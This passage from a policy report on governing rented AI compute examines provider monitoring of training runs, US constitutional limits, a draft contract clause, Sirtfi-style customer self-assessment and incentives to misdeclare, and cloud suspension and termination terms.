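In theory, a disguised training run is the easiest to detect, because fake activity can only add to the computing that training needs and so cannot bring the measurements below the limits. But an honest customer that uses 3,000 chips to answer the public's questions would also exceed the rate limit. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because they expect few customers of this size. They did not test the method on real jobs, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

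The number of providers could also be a problem. About 3,250 H100s can reach a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, a much smaller cluster than the most advanced models need. More than ten companies could probably supply a cluster of that size, and a developer could choose a provider that did not take part.

Participating providers would have to share each customer's identifier and the size, dates and data transfers of its large jobs. Seferis and Fist suggest that identifiers could replace legal names to protect privacy. This works only if every provider uses the same identifier for the same customer, so somebody must still keep a list that links identifiers to companies.

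They consider the exchange technically easy and see politics as the main obstacle, since governments in the US, Europe and China would have to cooperate. Existing contracts are another obstacle. CoreWeave may compile statistics about how Meta uses its service but may use them only if they do not identify Meta, so a voluntary exchange of customer records between providers would be hard to reconcile with that contract. A legal duty would give CoreWeave a firmer basis than an industry agreement, because it may disclose information about Meta in response to a binding court order or subpoena.

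### Constitutional limits on monitoring

If an alarm leads to an inspection, a regulator may want to examine the model or its training data. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that a US law forcing providers to open encrypted data could violate the Constitution in two ways.

The Fourth Amendment protects customers against unreasonable searches by the government, but not against searches that a provider makes for its own reasons. A provider that searches mainly because the government told it to may count as the government's agent. Courts have considered this question in cases about child abuse images. In one, *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent, because the law required it to report such images but not to look for them. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal would not have made providers agents either, because they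 would have had to report only what they knew. That reasoning would not cover a duty to search training data.

The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. AWS, Microsoft and Google offer encryption with keys held by the customer, and "confidential computing", which protects data from the provider even while a chip is processing it. Lu compares using these to locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, comparing encryption to writing in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected from a translator. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, though Lu finds support in its more recent rulings on mobile phones, which treat large stores of digital data as especially private.

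Lu's second objection is that a provider forced to write a tool for breaking its own encryption would have to contradict its public promises about privacy. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and US courts have accepted that some computer code is speech. This argument is weaker than her first, because courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a task, and several scholars would put a decryption tool in the second group. The best-known dispute, over the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help unlock an iPhone, ended without a ruling because the FBI got into the phone another way.

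Lu herself notes that neither objection has much force if regulators ask only for billing-level data. People generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company for its ordinary business, such as the phone numbers they dial. She expects courts to treat the amount of computing a customer bought the same way. Requiring providers to report it would probably satisfy the First Amendment too, because the information is factual and providers already have it. Asking a provider to judge whether a model could help in cyberattacks, as the 2024 proposal did, would be riskier because the answer is partly an opinion.

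Billing data are enough to calculate the start-up's 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and combined with power and traffic data they may be enough to recognise training. They cannot show whether the model is dangerous. Lu accepts that less information is less useful to regulators. A regulator could use the amount of computing to decide which developers to question, so the provider would not need to break encryption.

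Some measurements fall between billing records and customer data. If software can distinguish ten types of model by monitoring the chips, detailed measurements might reveal a design the start-up considers a trade secret. Chip-hours reveal much less, so a contract should not treat all "usage data" alike.

Contract wording may also affect customers' rights. US courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms amounts to consent to a search. In *United States v. DiTomasso*, a court distinguished a policy that mentioned law enforcement only in passing from one that clearly said the company would help the police. A precise monitoring clause is therefore fairer to the start-up than a vague one, since the start-up can better understand what it is giving up.

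### A draft purpose clause

The cloud provider could put the following clause in its contract with the reseller, and the reseller would pass it on to the start-up. The start-up's statement has to reach the provider, because the reseller cannot measure what the chips are doing.

1. **Purpose.** The Customer shall state in the order form whether it will train, fine-tune or run models, what kind of models they are, and how many operations it expects the largest to need. It shall use the machines only for this purpose, as amended by any notice under paragraph 3.
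2. **Work elsewhere.** If the Customer trains the same model on other machines before, during or after the rental, it shall also state the expected total for all of them.
3. **Change of use.** The Customer shall notify the Provider five business days before it starts a different kind of work, lets another organisation use the machines, or connects machines elsewhere to the same run. It shall do the same if it expects a model to exceed the stated number of operations by more than 25%. If it could not have known in time, it shall notify the Provider within one business day of learning of the change.
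4. **Small tests.** The Customer need not report its own tests if they use less than 1% of the rented chip-hours in total.
5. **Estimate.** The Provider may estimate the number of operations from the chips, their peak rate for 16-bit numbers, the hours of use and a utilisation of 40%. The Customer may offer better figures.
6. **Permitted data.** For this clause, the Provider may use billing records, the network layout, power use and the volume of traffic. It shall not read the Customer's code, training data or model, and shall measure activity inside the chips only if the Customer agrees.
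7. **Differences.** If these data do not fit the stated purpose, the Customer shall explain the difference within three business days. A difference alone is not a breach.
8. **Confidentiality.** The Provider shall use the statement and the estimate only to apply this contract and to meet its legal duties. It shall not show them to any team that develops or sells AI models.

Suppose the start-up finishes training after 70 days and uses the last 20 to offer the model to the public. It would have to give notice because running a model is a different kind of work from training one. If it gave no notice, the provider would probably see internet traffic rise and the load begin to vary, and could ask why. The notice does not need the provider's approval, although other terms, such as the ban on supplying restricted companies, still apply.

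The provider would be much less likely to notice a drug company fine-tuning the model on 64 chips, less than 1% of the cluster. The exemption for small tests therefore covers only the start-up's own work. Paragraph 2 addresses training in stages, which a provider may miss if it sees only its own machines.

The 25% limit allows for some gain in efficiency, since the start-up would exceed it only if utilisation rose from the expected 40% to above 50%. The provider's estimate assumes 40% utilisation and would not show such a rise, so the start-up would have to report it from its own measurements.

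The start-up may object that its plans are valuable, since the size and dates of a training run can suggest when a company will release its next model, and some cloud providers develop competing models or own shares in firms that do. Paragraph 8 helps, but the start-up would struggle to check whether the provider complies. The start-up could keep the statement general, for example "training one language model, up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations", and leave out the model's design and release date. ACCESS similarly protects plans by forbidding people to upload allocation proposals to unapproved generative AI tools.

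## Self-assessment: customers who declare their own compliance

A provider can tell from power and traffic data that a start-up is training a model on 8,192 chips, but not whether the start-up cancels the logins of people who leave or fixes known flaws in its software. To find out, the provider has to send an auditor or ask. Research federations take the second approach in Sirtfi, their trust framework for incident response. Organisations compare their own security with a short list of requirements and declare that they meet them.

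### The sixteen statements of Sirtfi

With federated login, a thief who steals one researcher's password can try it on services at many other organisations, whose staff may not know whom to call. The federations have no central authority to assign responsibilities. REFEDS's *A Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity (Sirtfi) Version 2* (2022) instead sets out 16 statements in four groups. An organisation must agree with all of them, whether it runs a login service (an identity provider) or a service that accepts those logins (a service provider).

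| Group | What the organisation declares |
|---|---|
| Operational security (6 statements) | It installs security patches promptly, manages other weaknesses in its software, and detects and acts on possible intrusions. It can contact its users and suspend their access. Someone has the authority to contain an attack and repair the damage. |
| Incident response (6) | It provides a security contact, answers requests for help, warns other organisations that seem to be involved and works with them. It respects users' privacy and the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that limit how far a recipient may pass information on. |
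| Traceability (2) | It keeps system records with accurate times and identifiers, for as long as its own policy or practice requires. |
| User rules (2) | It has rules of use and a way to notify all users of them. |

Version 2 adds a duty to warn others. Version 1 required an organisation to respond and cooperate, but not to initiate contact.

Four of the Sirtfi statements require action in a "timely manner", and none gives a number of days. One university could patch its servers overnight and another in a month, and both could declare compliance. Each organisation also decides how thoroughly to apply the statements, giving most attention to the systems that handle federated logins. REFEDS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the bar as low and says most organisations should comply easily, because Sirtfi's main aim is to help them cooperate in an incident. Under one stricter answer, the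 patching statement rules out unsupported software.

According to REFEDS's *Guide for Federation Participants*, an organisation that can agree with every statement is compliant. It then gives its federation the name and email address of a security contact. The name can be a team's, and the contact may work for another organisation, but nobody may publicly archive messages sent to the contact.

Before adding a Sirtfi mark to an organisation's public entry, the federation's registrar checks only that the organisation has a published security contact and either claims to have passed its self-assessment or is already under a policy that covers the same requirements. Registrars do not have to renew the mark, because REFEDS expects compliant organisations to stay compliant. An organisation must lose the mark if it can no longer comply or withdraws its contact, but it may be the only one to know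 that it has, for example, stopped installing patches.

### How SAFIRE assessed itself

SAFIRE, the South African Identity Federation, passes its members' logins through a central hub, so their security depends partly on SAFIRE's. SAFIRE (2017) therefore assessed the hub against version 1 and published its evidence for each statement, which is more than it normally requires of members.

| Subject | SAFIRE's evidence |
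|---|---|
| Patches | Servers install operating system patches automatically, and staff follow security announcements for other critical software. |
| Other weaknesses | Staff review outstanding patches every working day. The security team of South Africa's research network had tested the systems. |
| Intruders | There are "only informal mechanisms", mainly a live display of system records in the office, where staff may notice something unusual. |
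| Incident response | The federation's staff handle incidents informally, with authority under the members' contract. |
| Records | Each server keeps them for a week, and a separate server keeps them for 183 days. |
| Traffic Light Protocol | Staff "will be sensitised" to it. |

An auditor could easily check the evidence on patches and records. The intrusion detection looks weak, but it doesn't fail any standard that Sirtfi sets. The last entry is a promise, yet the federation's project director signed a letter at the end of the assessment confirming that SAFIRE already satisfied every statement. The only outside test came from the security team of the research network that SAFIRE's operator belongs to.

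The 2017 document is detailed enough for readers to disagree with it. SAFIRE's current declaration, for version 2, dates from October 2025 and contains only the scope, the claim of compliance and a signature, so a reader can't tell whether anyone still watches an office display for intruders. The declaration lists no assessment between July 2018 and October 2025. It also dates the first assessment to 21 July 2017, a month later than the original, a small error that an outside reviewer might have caught.

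Members submit a similar letter on headed paper, signed by the person responsible for the assessment, and SAFIRE publishes a redacted copy. In its 2020 letter, the University of the Western Cape gives the date of its self-assessment and attests that its login service met version 1. SAFIRE checks members' security contacts every year and uses this review to reaffirm their compliance, although a reply to an email doesn't show that a member has patched its systems.

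In July 2025, SAFIRE added a more useful question. It asked identity providers which software version they were running, and it can compare the answers with lists of known flaws (SAFIRE, 2025). Members' contracts had always required them to install patches, but SAFIRE had not enforced this, and several were using outdated login software with known weaknesses, some of it more than ten years old. SAFIRE does not say whether any of these members had declared Sirtfi compliance, so the case shows only that members may not keep a promise nobody checks.

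SAFIRE made Sirtfi compulsory for new identity providers in September 2025. Existing ones had until 1 March 2026 to comply. After that, SAFIRE would stop publishing their entries to eduGAIN, and from April it could suspend them. A member could instead explain in writing why it did not comply. If SAFIRE accepted the reasons, it could publish a summary and defer enforcement for up to a year, but the member would not get the Sirtfi mark and would still have to replace vulnerable software.

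### InCommon makes Sirtfi compulsory

At the end of 2025, roughly a third of the services in eduGAIN had declared compliance. GÉANT's *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator* (2026) gives 3,577 out of 10,126 in one table, but its separate figures for identity and service providers add up to 3,444. By the second count, 52% of service providers and 23% of identity providers had declared compliance.

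Most of these declarations come from InCommon, the US research federation run by Internet2. InCommon had 2,425 of the 3,393 declared services, according to figures published in October 2025 (eduGAIN, 2025). Outside InCommon, only 13% of services had made the declaration.

| Federation | Services | With a security contact | Declaring Sirtfi |
|---|---|---|---|
| InCommon (US) | 2,433 | 100% | 99.7% |
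| SURFconext (Netherlands) | 226 | 91% | 89% |
| SWAMID (Sweden) | 129 | 91% | 29% |
| DFN-AAI (Germany) | 553 | 91% | 13% |
| UK federation | 1,474 | 8% | 3% |

A service that has not declared its compliance may still be secure. Most German and Swedish services publish a contact and may well meet the other requirements without having declared it.

InCommon reached almost 100% adoption of Sirtfi by making it a condition of membership. Its second set of "Baseline Expectations", in force since 19 July 2021, requires Sirtfi version 1, up-to-date encryption and, for identity providers, a web page for login errors. InCommon's *Federation Site Administrators Receive Baseline Expectations Notices* (2021) reported that fewer than 10% of participants met all three requirements that March. *The Time to Meet InCommon Baseline Expectations 2 Requirements is Fast Approaching* (Bantz and Wu, 2021) put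 the figure at 80% of organisations by 9 November.

Members had agreed to the requirements in an open consultation, and Bantz, who sat on InCommon's trust and assurance board, reported questions about them but no objections. It probably helped that members had to prove little. In InCommon's *Baseline Expectations office hours* (2021), staff told members that Sirtfi relied on self-attestation and that they did not need to publish a compliance statement. Anyone who doubts a member's claim can start a dispute, in which other members assess the practice and agree on any repairs. InCommon can remove a member's service only if the trust and assurance board recommends it and the steering committee approves.

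Internet2 reports that InCommon removed 30 services in December 2022 for failing to meet the expectations. But among the remaining cases, it recommended keeping certain services that had never acknowledged Sirtfi, including 19 run by the company BoardEffect, to avoid interrupting users' access. Their entries would stay frozen until the owners acknowledged Sirtfi. A compute provider could face the same problem with a customer whose model many people use, because cutting off the customer would also hurt those users.

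### Was the declared compliance real?

InCommon's encryption requirement is a useful comparison because anyone can test encryption from outside. InCommon graded its identity providers' connections and initially asked for an A. The share with an A rose from 32% in April 2021 to 74% in September 2022, while another 22% had a B, which InCommon came to accept when counting progress. By October 2022, 98% of identity providers had declared Sirtfi compliance. The two requirements differ, so these figures do not show that any declaration was false. But on the requirement InCommon could measure, many identity providers took more than a year to reach the original standard or had still not reached it.

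Exercises have found errors in the one part of Sirtfi that outsiders can readily test. *SIRTFI Exercise Planning Working Group End of 2022 After Action Report* (Lewis, 2022) describes an exercise with ten volunteer organisations from InCommon. One had published the wrong security contact, and another's alerts for incoming messages did not work. Both fixed the fault before the main exercise. Ten organisations are too few to estimate an error rate, and volunteers are probably better prepared than other members.

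eduGAIN's October figures include apparent breaches of the registration rules as well. In two federations, at least four services had the Sirtfi mark but no security contact, although registrars must check for one. That is about one declaration in 850.

Later exercises showed that staff didn't always know what their organisations had promised. *In Federation Security Incidents, You Alone Are Not Enough* (Lewis, 2025) reports that in an exercise for 13 security teams, some teams were new to Sirtfi and others were reluctant to share information. Traffic Light labels on some messages prevented teams from passing on critical details. *Bridging Federated Incident Response Gaps Through InCommon’s SIRTFI Exercise* (Roy and Boateng, 2026) concludes that declaring compliance does not automatically create trust in practice.

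The evidence suggests that inaccurate declarations result more from neglect than from dishonesty. For example, a contact changes jobs, an alert stops working, or the person who made the declaration never told the security team about it. InCommon acknowledged in 2023 that declarations can become less accurate over time and began to add checks for outdated entries.

### Statements that commercial customers make

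Commercial customers also make promises that may go unchecked. In a contract, a representation is a statement of fact that the other side relies on, and a warranty is a promise that a statement is true. Customers who accept the AWS Customer Agreement, for example, represent and warrant that neither they nor anyone who owns or controls them is under sanctions. AWS can check this only in part, by comparing names with official lists.

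If a warranty is false, the provider can usually end the contract and claim damages. But damages compensate for a loss, and a provider that has received its full $44 million may not have lost much. The parties could agree on a larger sum in advance, although US courts may refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the likely harm.

A false export declaration can carry much heavier penalties. US export rules prohibit false statements to BIS, including those made indirectly through another person, so the start-up could be liable if it lies to the provider about its parent and the provider passes the lie on to BIS. The maximum civil fine is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and prison sentences of up to 20 years. BIS can investigate declarations, though it does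 not audit every one.

Unlike self-assessments, security certificates require an outside audit. For ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard on managing information security, an outside body audits the company, returns every year and repeats the full audit every three years. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's security controls. In the more thorough version, Type 2, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over several months. Cloud providers usually get these certificates to reassure their customers and rarely ask customers to have them.

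| Statement | Outside check | Likely cost if false |
|---|---|---|
| Sirtfi declaration | None required | Loss of the mark, possibly removal from the federation |
| Contract warranty | None, unless the provider makes one | Termination and damages |
| Export declaration | Provider's ownership check, possible BIS investigation | Fines or prison |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Certification body | Loss of the certificate and of customers |
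| SOC 2 report | Independent accountant | A critical report, or fraud claims if the company misled the accountant |

An audit may not suit a 90-day rental. If the start-up began a three-month Type 2 examination on the first day, it would finish training before the accountant finished the report. A certificate the start-up already holds would be more useful, but only if it covers the systems used for training, since many certificates cover just part of a company.

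### When a false declaration pays

A customer that cares only about money gains from a false declaration when

gain > chance of detection × loss if detected

The gain is what the customer saves by not complying. The table compares a university with the start-up. Its figures are invented, except for the rental price of about $490,000 a day, which is the one assumed earlier.

| | Gain | Chance of detection | Loss if detected | Expected loss | Does lying pay? |
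|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | $50,000 | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | No |
| Start-up that must comply before it begins | $9.8 million | 10% | $30 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Same start-up, with an audit | $9.8 million | 50% | $30 million | $15 million | No |
| Start-up that may begin and comply later | $300,000 | 10% | $30 million | $3 million | No |

The university saves $50,000 a year by leaving old login software in place. If its federation found out and expelled the university, staff and students would lose access to journals and shared computers, at an assumed cost of $2 million. Even a 10% chance of expulsion makes honesty cheaper. The university will also need the same partners for decades, and those partners talk to one another.

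But the result depends on the federation being willing to remove the university. If the university expects only a request to update the software and $50,000 of urgent work, its expected loss falls to $5,000 and the false declaration saves it money.

The start-up needs 20 days to fix its security, during which the reserved chips would stand idle at a cost of $9.8 million. If it lies and the provider finds out halfway through, it loses $22 million of unused rental and, on this assumption, $8 million from a late release. Lying has a lower expected cost unless the chance of detection is above 33%. The start-up may also never need this provider again, and its next provider may not hear why it left.

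Raising the penalty has limited effect, because a start-up can't pay more than it has. At a 10% chance of detection, the loss would have to exceed $98 million to deter the customer. The loss from termination also shrinks every day, and by day 85 only $2.5 million of the rental remains. A provider that wants a constant deterrent could hold a deposit until the rental ends, but it will usually do better to check early.

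It can also reduce the gain from lying, as SAFIRE does when it accepts written reasons for not complying. If the start-up may admit a gap and fix it during training, it no longer has to choose between lying and 20 idle days. Lying then saves only the cost of the work, which is $300,000 in this example.

A promise to comply later can also be false. In October 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle US government claims over cybersecurity in 15 defence and NASA contracts. The government alleged, among other things, that the university had misstated when it expected to fix known gaps. The settlement did not establish liability, but it suggests universities do not always have enough reason to be careful. A former employee brought the case and received $250,000 of the settlement. Such rewards make detection more likely because employees know things an outside auditor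 might miss.

### A ten-line self-assessment for the start-up

REFEDS suggests Sirtfi as a starting point for contracts with subcontractors, and a compute provider could also adapt it for customers. The list below replaces "timely" with deadlines where possible and adds subjects relevant to a training run.

| | The start-up declares that: | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A security contact who may disconnect machines answers at any hour. | Provider, by calling |
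| 2 | Only the machines on an attached list accept connections from the internet. | Provider, from network settings and traffic |
| 3 | Its work matches the purpose and number of operations in the order form. | Provider, approximately, from billing, power and traffic data |
| 4 | Copies of the model leave the cluster only in encrypted form and only for listed destinations. | Provider for the destinations, auditor for the encryption |
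| 5 | It fixes serious known flaws in its software within seven days. | Provider for machines visible from the internet, auditor for the rest |
| 6 | Every account belongs to one named person, who logs in with a password and a second proof of identity. | Auditor |
| 7 | It cancels the access of anyone who leaves within one business day. | Auditor |
| 8 | It keeps login and network records for 183 days, outside the cluster. | Auditor |
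| 9 | Its declaration of owners, lenders and other funders is complete. | Auditor |
| 10 | It has practised its response to a stolen password and a stolen model within the past six months. | Auditor |

The start-up should attach one or two sentences of evidence to each line, as SAFIRE did in 2017. On line 7, for example, it could name the person who cancels accounts and explain how that person learns that someone has left. The chief executive and the person who made the assessment should both sign. The reseller should pass the document to the provider unchanged, and both should keep it confidential because it describes the start-up's defences.

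The start-up may answer "not yet" to lines 5 to 8 and 10 if it gives a repair date within the first 20 days of the rental. It should send evidence of the repair on that date. The provider should require the other lines from the start, since an open connection or an unanswered telephone could let an intruder take the model in the first week.

Line 9 always needs an outside check. A grace period doesn't help a start-up with a hidden parent in a restricted country, because it could lose the chips by answering honestly. If the finished model is worth $200 million to the parent, a 50% chance of losing $30 million will not deter a false answer. An auditor should compare the declaration with bank records and investment agreements before the provider hands over the machines.

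The provider could pick two of the other four auditor-only lines at random in the first fortnight. If one of the four were false, a competent auditor would have about a 50% chance of finding it, which is above the 33% needed to deter the start-up in the example. Checking one line would give only a 25% chance. Auditing line 9 and the two random lines would cost an assumed $40,000, adding less than 0.1% to the rental price. A customer renting 64 chips for a week would pay only about $27,000, so for small customers the provider should rely on the lines it can check itself.

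## Suspending and ending access

A provider that discovers a false declaration can temporarily suspend the customer's access or terminate the contract. On a short rental, the two can have the same effect. The start-up has its 8,192 chips for only 90 days, so if a suspension lasts until day 90, the start-up will not regain access.

### What a suspension clause has to settle

A suspension clause should state what triggers a suspension, who decides, how much notice the customer gets, how much of the service stops and how long the customer has to fix the problem. It should also cover the customer's data, payment during the suspension, and appeals. The table compares five published documents, including Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement (March 2019). A dash means the document's suspension terms contain no rule on that point.

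| | IRIS (WISE text) | ACCESS | AWS | Microsoft | CoreWeave, public terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Administrative, operational or security reasons | – | Security risk, possible harm or liability, possible fraud, material breach, non-payment, insolvency | Risk to customer data, unanswered infringement claim, non-payment, any breach | Material breach or payment problem |
| Who decides | – | The body that granted access, the PI or the machine's operator | AWS, on reasonable grounds | Microsoft | CoreWeave |
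| Notice | None | – | At the moment of suspension | In advance unless urgent; 30 days for non-payment | None for a material breach |
| Scope | – | – | Any part or all | Minimum necessary | Reserved chips |
| Time to fix | – | – | 30 days, if a remedy is possible | 60 days | – |
| Data | – | Users keep their own backups | No retrieval period if AWS terminates for cause | Microsoft may delete it on termination | Customer must export it before the account closes |
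| Payment | No compensation | – | Customer pays whatever AWS bills | – | Charges run to the end of the month |
| Appeal | – | – | – | – | – |

IRIS can suspend a researcher's access even if they have done nothing wrong, for example to repair the machine. The researcher loses time and IRIS refuses to compensate them, but the refusal matters less than it would on a commercial cloud because they have paid nothing.

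ACCESS lets three kinds of bodies suspend or end a user's access without each other's agreement. This makes it easy to stop a misused account quickly. But the policy does not specify which of them can restore access, so a wrongly suspended user may not know whom to ask.

New Zealand eScience Infrastructure (NeSI), a research computing service that is now part of the state-owned company REANNZ, may suspend access for a user who seems to be breaking the rules and discuss the matter with the project's owner and the user's employer. If it has to protect the service or other people's work, it can also halt running programs, block logins and end the project. The discussion works as an informal appeal because the employer can speak up for the user, but the start-up has no employer to do this.

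AWS's grounds for suspension are broad because several depend on what "could" happen. AWS may suspend a customer whose use could harm its systems or expose anyone to liability. It must determine this reasonably, and a court can review whether it did, but a final judgment is unlikely within the start-up's 90-day rental. AWS can also end its standard agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, which is a third of that rental.

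Microsoft suspends only the part of the service it needs to, and only while the problem lasts. If a password is stolen, for example, it might suspend one of the start-up's accounts rather than the whole cluster. If the customer has not fully dealt with the problem after 60 days, Microsoft may end the subscription and delete the data without a retention period. It may also end a subscription after more than two suspensions in 12 months, even if the customer fixed each problem promptly.

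None of the five documents includes an appeal in its suspension terms, but under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, the owner of a suspended project receives an email with instructions for appealing. Google Cloud answers most appeals within two business days. If it suspended the start-up on a Friday evening, an answer might not arrive until Tuesday evening, after four idle days.

Google also suspends a cloud project if it disables the account of the project's only owner, even for an unrelated violation, such as one in Google Photos. Google Cloud recommends naming more than one owner or placing projects under an organisation's account.

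The start-up's reseller can also stop the run. Google Cloud lets resellers suspend their own customers for late payment, among other reasons, and the customer then has to resolve the matter with the reseller. When Google suspends a billing account, everything attached to that account stops. If the reseller holds the account and falls behind on its payments, the start-up could lose access to its chips even if it has paid the reseller on time.

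### Refunds on a cancelled reservation

CoreWeave's public terms let it suspend reserved chips immediately after a material violation and cancel the order from the last day of that month. The customer pays until the cancellation takes effect, so a suspension early in the month costs it more than a late one. If the start-up's rental began on 1 June, it would pay for about four idle weeks after a suspension on 2 June, but only a day or two after one on 29 June.

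The customer then gets a refund for the remaining term. At the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 60 unused days are worth $29.5 million. But CoreWeave charges for the period before cancellation at its on-demand rate and deducts that charge from the refund. In 2025 its website listed a machine with eight H100s at $49.24 an hour on demand, or about $6.16 per chip. At that price, 30 days would cost $36.3 million.

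If CoreWeave deducted the whole charge, the start-up would get nothing back. If it deducted only the difference between the on-demand price and the reserved price, the refund would be about $7.9 million. The first reading fits the wording better, although it makes the start-up pay twice for the same month. A customer should settle which reading applies before signing.

CoreWeave also has wide discretion over what counts as a violation. It may act against uses that its acceptable use policy does not describe if it decides they fall within the policy's scope.

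### What OpenAI and Meta negotiated

Large customers can replace the published clauses. Google Cloud's standard terms, for instance, do not apply to customers that have signed a separate offline version (Google Cloud, 2026).

Unlike CoreWeave's public terms, its contract with OpenAI prohibits suspension except for listed reasons. These include a court or law-enforcement order, a binding demand from a regulator, agreed maintenance, events outside CoreWeave's control, and undisputed fees that remain unpaid after a grace period. CoreWeave must tell OpenAI the cause immediately, restore service as soon as it reasonably can, and help OpenAI challenge a law-enforcement order if OpenAI wishes. OpenAI pays nothing for the lost time unless its own breach was the sole cause of the order or demand.

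Unlawful use and breaches of the AUP are not on the list. CoreWeave's only remedy for either is to make OpenAI cover claims that other people bring against CoreWeave. The contract's general limit on liability does not apply to this duty, so a serious misuse could cost OpenAI a great deal, but only if someone brings a claim. An unlawful training run could continue until a court or regulator ordered CoreWeave to stop it.

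Either side can still terminate for other material breaches that the other side does not fix in time. Even then, CoreWeave has to keep providing the service for a transition period, at OpenAI's expense, which could let OpenAI finish a training run or move it. The length of that period is redacted in the public copy of the contract, as is a condition that applies if OpenAI has not paid its bills.

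Meta has much less protection. CoreWeave may limit or suspend Meta's service "in CoreWeave's sole discretion" for emergency maintenance, to protect its network, or to obey a government order. A breach of the acceptable use policy is a breach of the contract. If a material breach continues after notice, CoreWeave can terminate and demand the remaining fees on all of Meta's orders, less whatever it earns by renting or selling the machines to someone else. Meta is a large customer with bargaining power, so size alone doesn't determine the terms a customer gets.

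### What a training run loses

Training software regularly saves a run's progress in a file called a checkpoint. The file contains the model's weights (the numbers it has learned), the optimiser's record of recent changes and the run's position in the training data. If the chips stop without warning, the run loses all work since the last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, the start-up would lose at most 8,192 chip-hours, worth $20,480.

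The checkpoints are worth far more. If the start-up lost access to its chips and the only copies of its checkpoints on day 60, it would lose $29.5 million of work, at least until the provider restored access. ACCESS makes researchers responsible for backing up their own data. The start-up should likewise keep a recent copy outside any account that the provider or reseller controls.

A suspended customer that has a copy of its checkpoint can resume training elsewhere. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full checkpoint, including the state of a common type of optimiser, might take about 1.4 terabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could move it in about 20 minutes. The customer can also continue training from the weights alone, although the run may be unstable until the optimiser's state is rebuilt.

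Finding replacement chips would take longer. Work that needed another 30 days on the original cluster would take about 120 days on 2,048 H100s, the most that AWS's published limit allows. The start-up would also have to pay for that computing time again if its first provider kept the prepaid rent.

### Switching off rented chips

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, based a policy recommendation to BIS on the ability to cut off a cloud customer. At the time, Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips that they could not buy. Heim and Egan argued that a seller cannot control who uses a chip or turn it off after export, but that a cloud customer receives only "point-in-time computing power", which the provider can restrict at any stage.

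Heim and Egan thought this meant that the government could wait before imposing a broader ban. It could let most Chinese companies rent chips, deny large amounts of computing only to those on the Entity List, and quickly extend the restrictions if new models turned out to be dangerous. They feared that an immediate ban would take business away from American providers and encourage China to develop its own technology.

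When a start-up rents 8,192 chips, the cloud provider can stop its training run within minutes. If the start-up had bought the chips and installed them in its own building, no provider could switch them off.

Switching off the chips stops only future computing. On day 45, the start-up has done half its training and can take the checkpoint elsewhere. By day 91, it has a finished model that may run on a single machine with eight chips. If a government waits for evidence that a particular model is dangerous, the training may already be over.

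Heim and Egan offer a partial answer. They expected American developers to reach each new generation of models first and report their safety tests to the government, so the government would learn of the danger before restricted customers caught up. But that reporting duty ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

The provider also needs a legal right to shut down a customer's work. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators to have the ability to do so. CoreWeave has that ability but has promised OpenAI not to use it except for the listed reasons. A binding order would release CoreWeave from that promise, but a call from a concerned official would not.

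Chip sellers can also put pressure on an owner by refusing further deliveries, as Nvidia's sellers reportedly threatened to do to neoclouds with Chinese customers. The owner's existing chips would keep running, though. Heim and Egan also mention research on mechanisms inside chips that could one day restrict their use.

The November 2026 rule relies much less on cutting customers off later, because it requires a licence before large-scale access begins. This approach is blunter, but it avoids the problem of acting after the training has finished.

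### The price of an idle day

An idle day of 196,608 chip-hours costs the start-up about $490,000 at the assumed price, or about $1.21 million at CoreWeave's 2025 list price. The lower figure is probably more accurate for a reservation this large, since large customers negotiate discounts.

A customer with a prepaid reservation usually bears the cost of time lost to a suspension. Customers cannot cancel Azure Capacity Blocks, and Microsoft gives no refund or credit for unused time unless it expressly says otherwise. AWS's blocks are also non-refundable. Neither rule has an obvious exception for a mistaken suspension.

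Full payment in advance makes it easier for a provider to suspend or end access. The provider already has the start-up's $44.2 million, so it would lose little from a suspension except the customer's goodwill. A long contract with monthly payments makes this harder. At the same daily price, a five-year rental would be worth about $897 million. A provider that ended it after one year would risk losing $718 million in future income and have to find a new customer for ageing chips.

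CoreWeave's contract with Meta deals with this by making Meta pay the remaining fees. That works only if the customer has the money, and a start-up that has just lost its training cluster may not. Lenders can add to the pressure. CoreWeave is allowed to disclose its OpenAI contract to lenders "who are necessary for CoreWeave to provide the Services", which suggests that loans for the machines depend on what customers have promised to pay.

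Termination is not a very believable threat against the biggest customers. A short suspension is more believable because the provider risks losing at most a few days' rent. A one-hour pause after a planned save would cost the start-up about $20,000 in idle chips, so a provider could reasonably order one on moderate suspicion. A two-week pause would cost $6.9 million and should require much stronger evidence.

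### Parler and an Israeli intelligence unit

On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS emailed the social network Parler to say that it would suspend Parler's account late the next day. AWS said that over several weeks it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such posts. It cut off all of Parler's hosting but promised to preserve the data and help Parler move it. Parler was offline until 15 February, when it returned with another host.

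Parler sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. AWS replied that it had suspended the account, not terminated it, and that it could suspend immediately. On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service, noting that Parler had not denied breaking the terms. AWS's current agreement still combines immediate suspension with a 30-day period before termination, so a customer can lose access to its machines while the contract is still in force.

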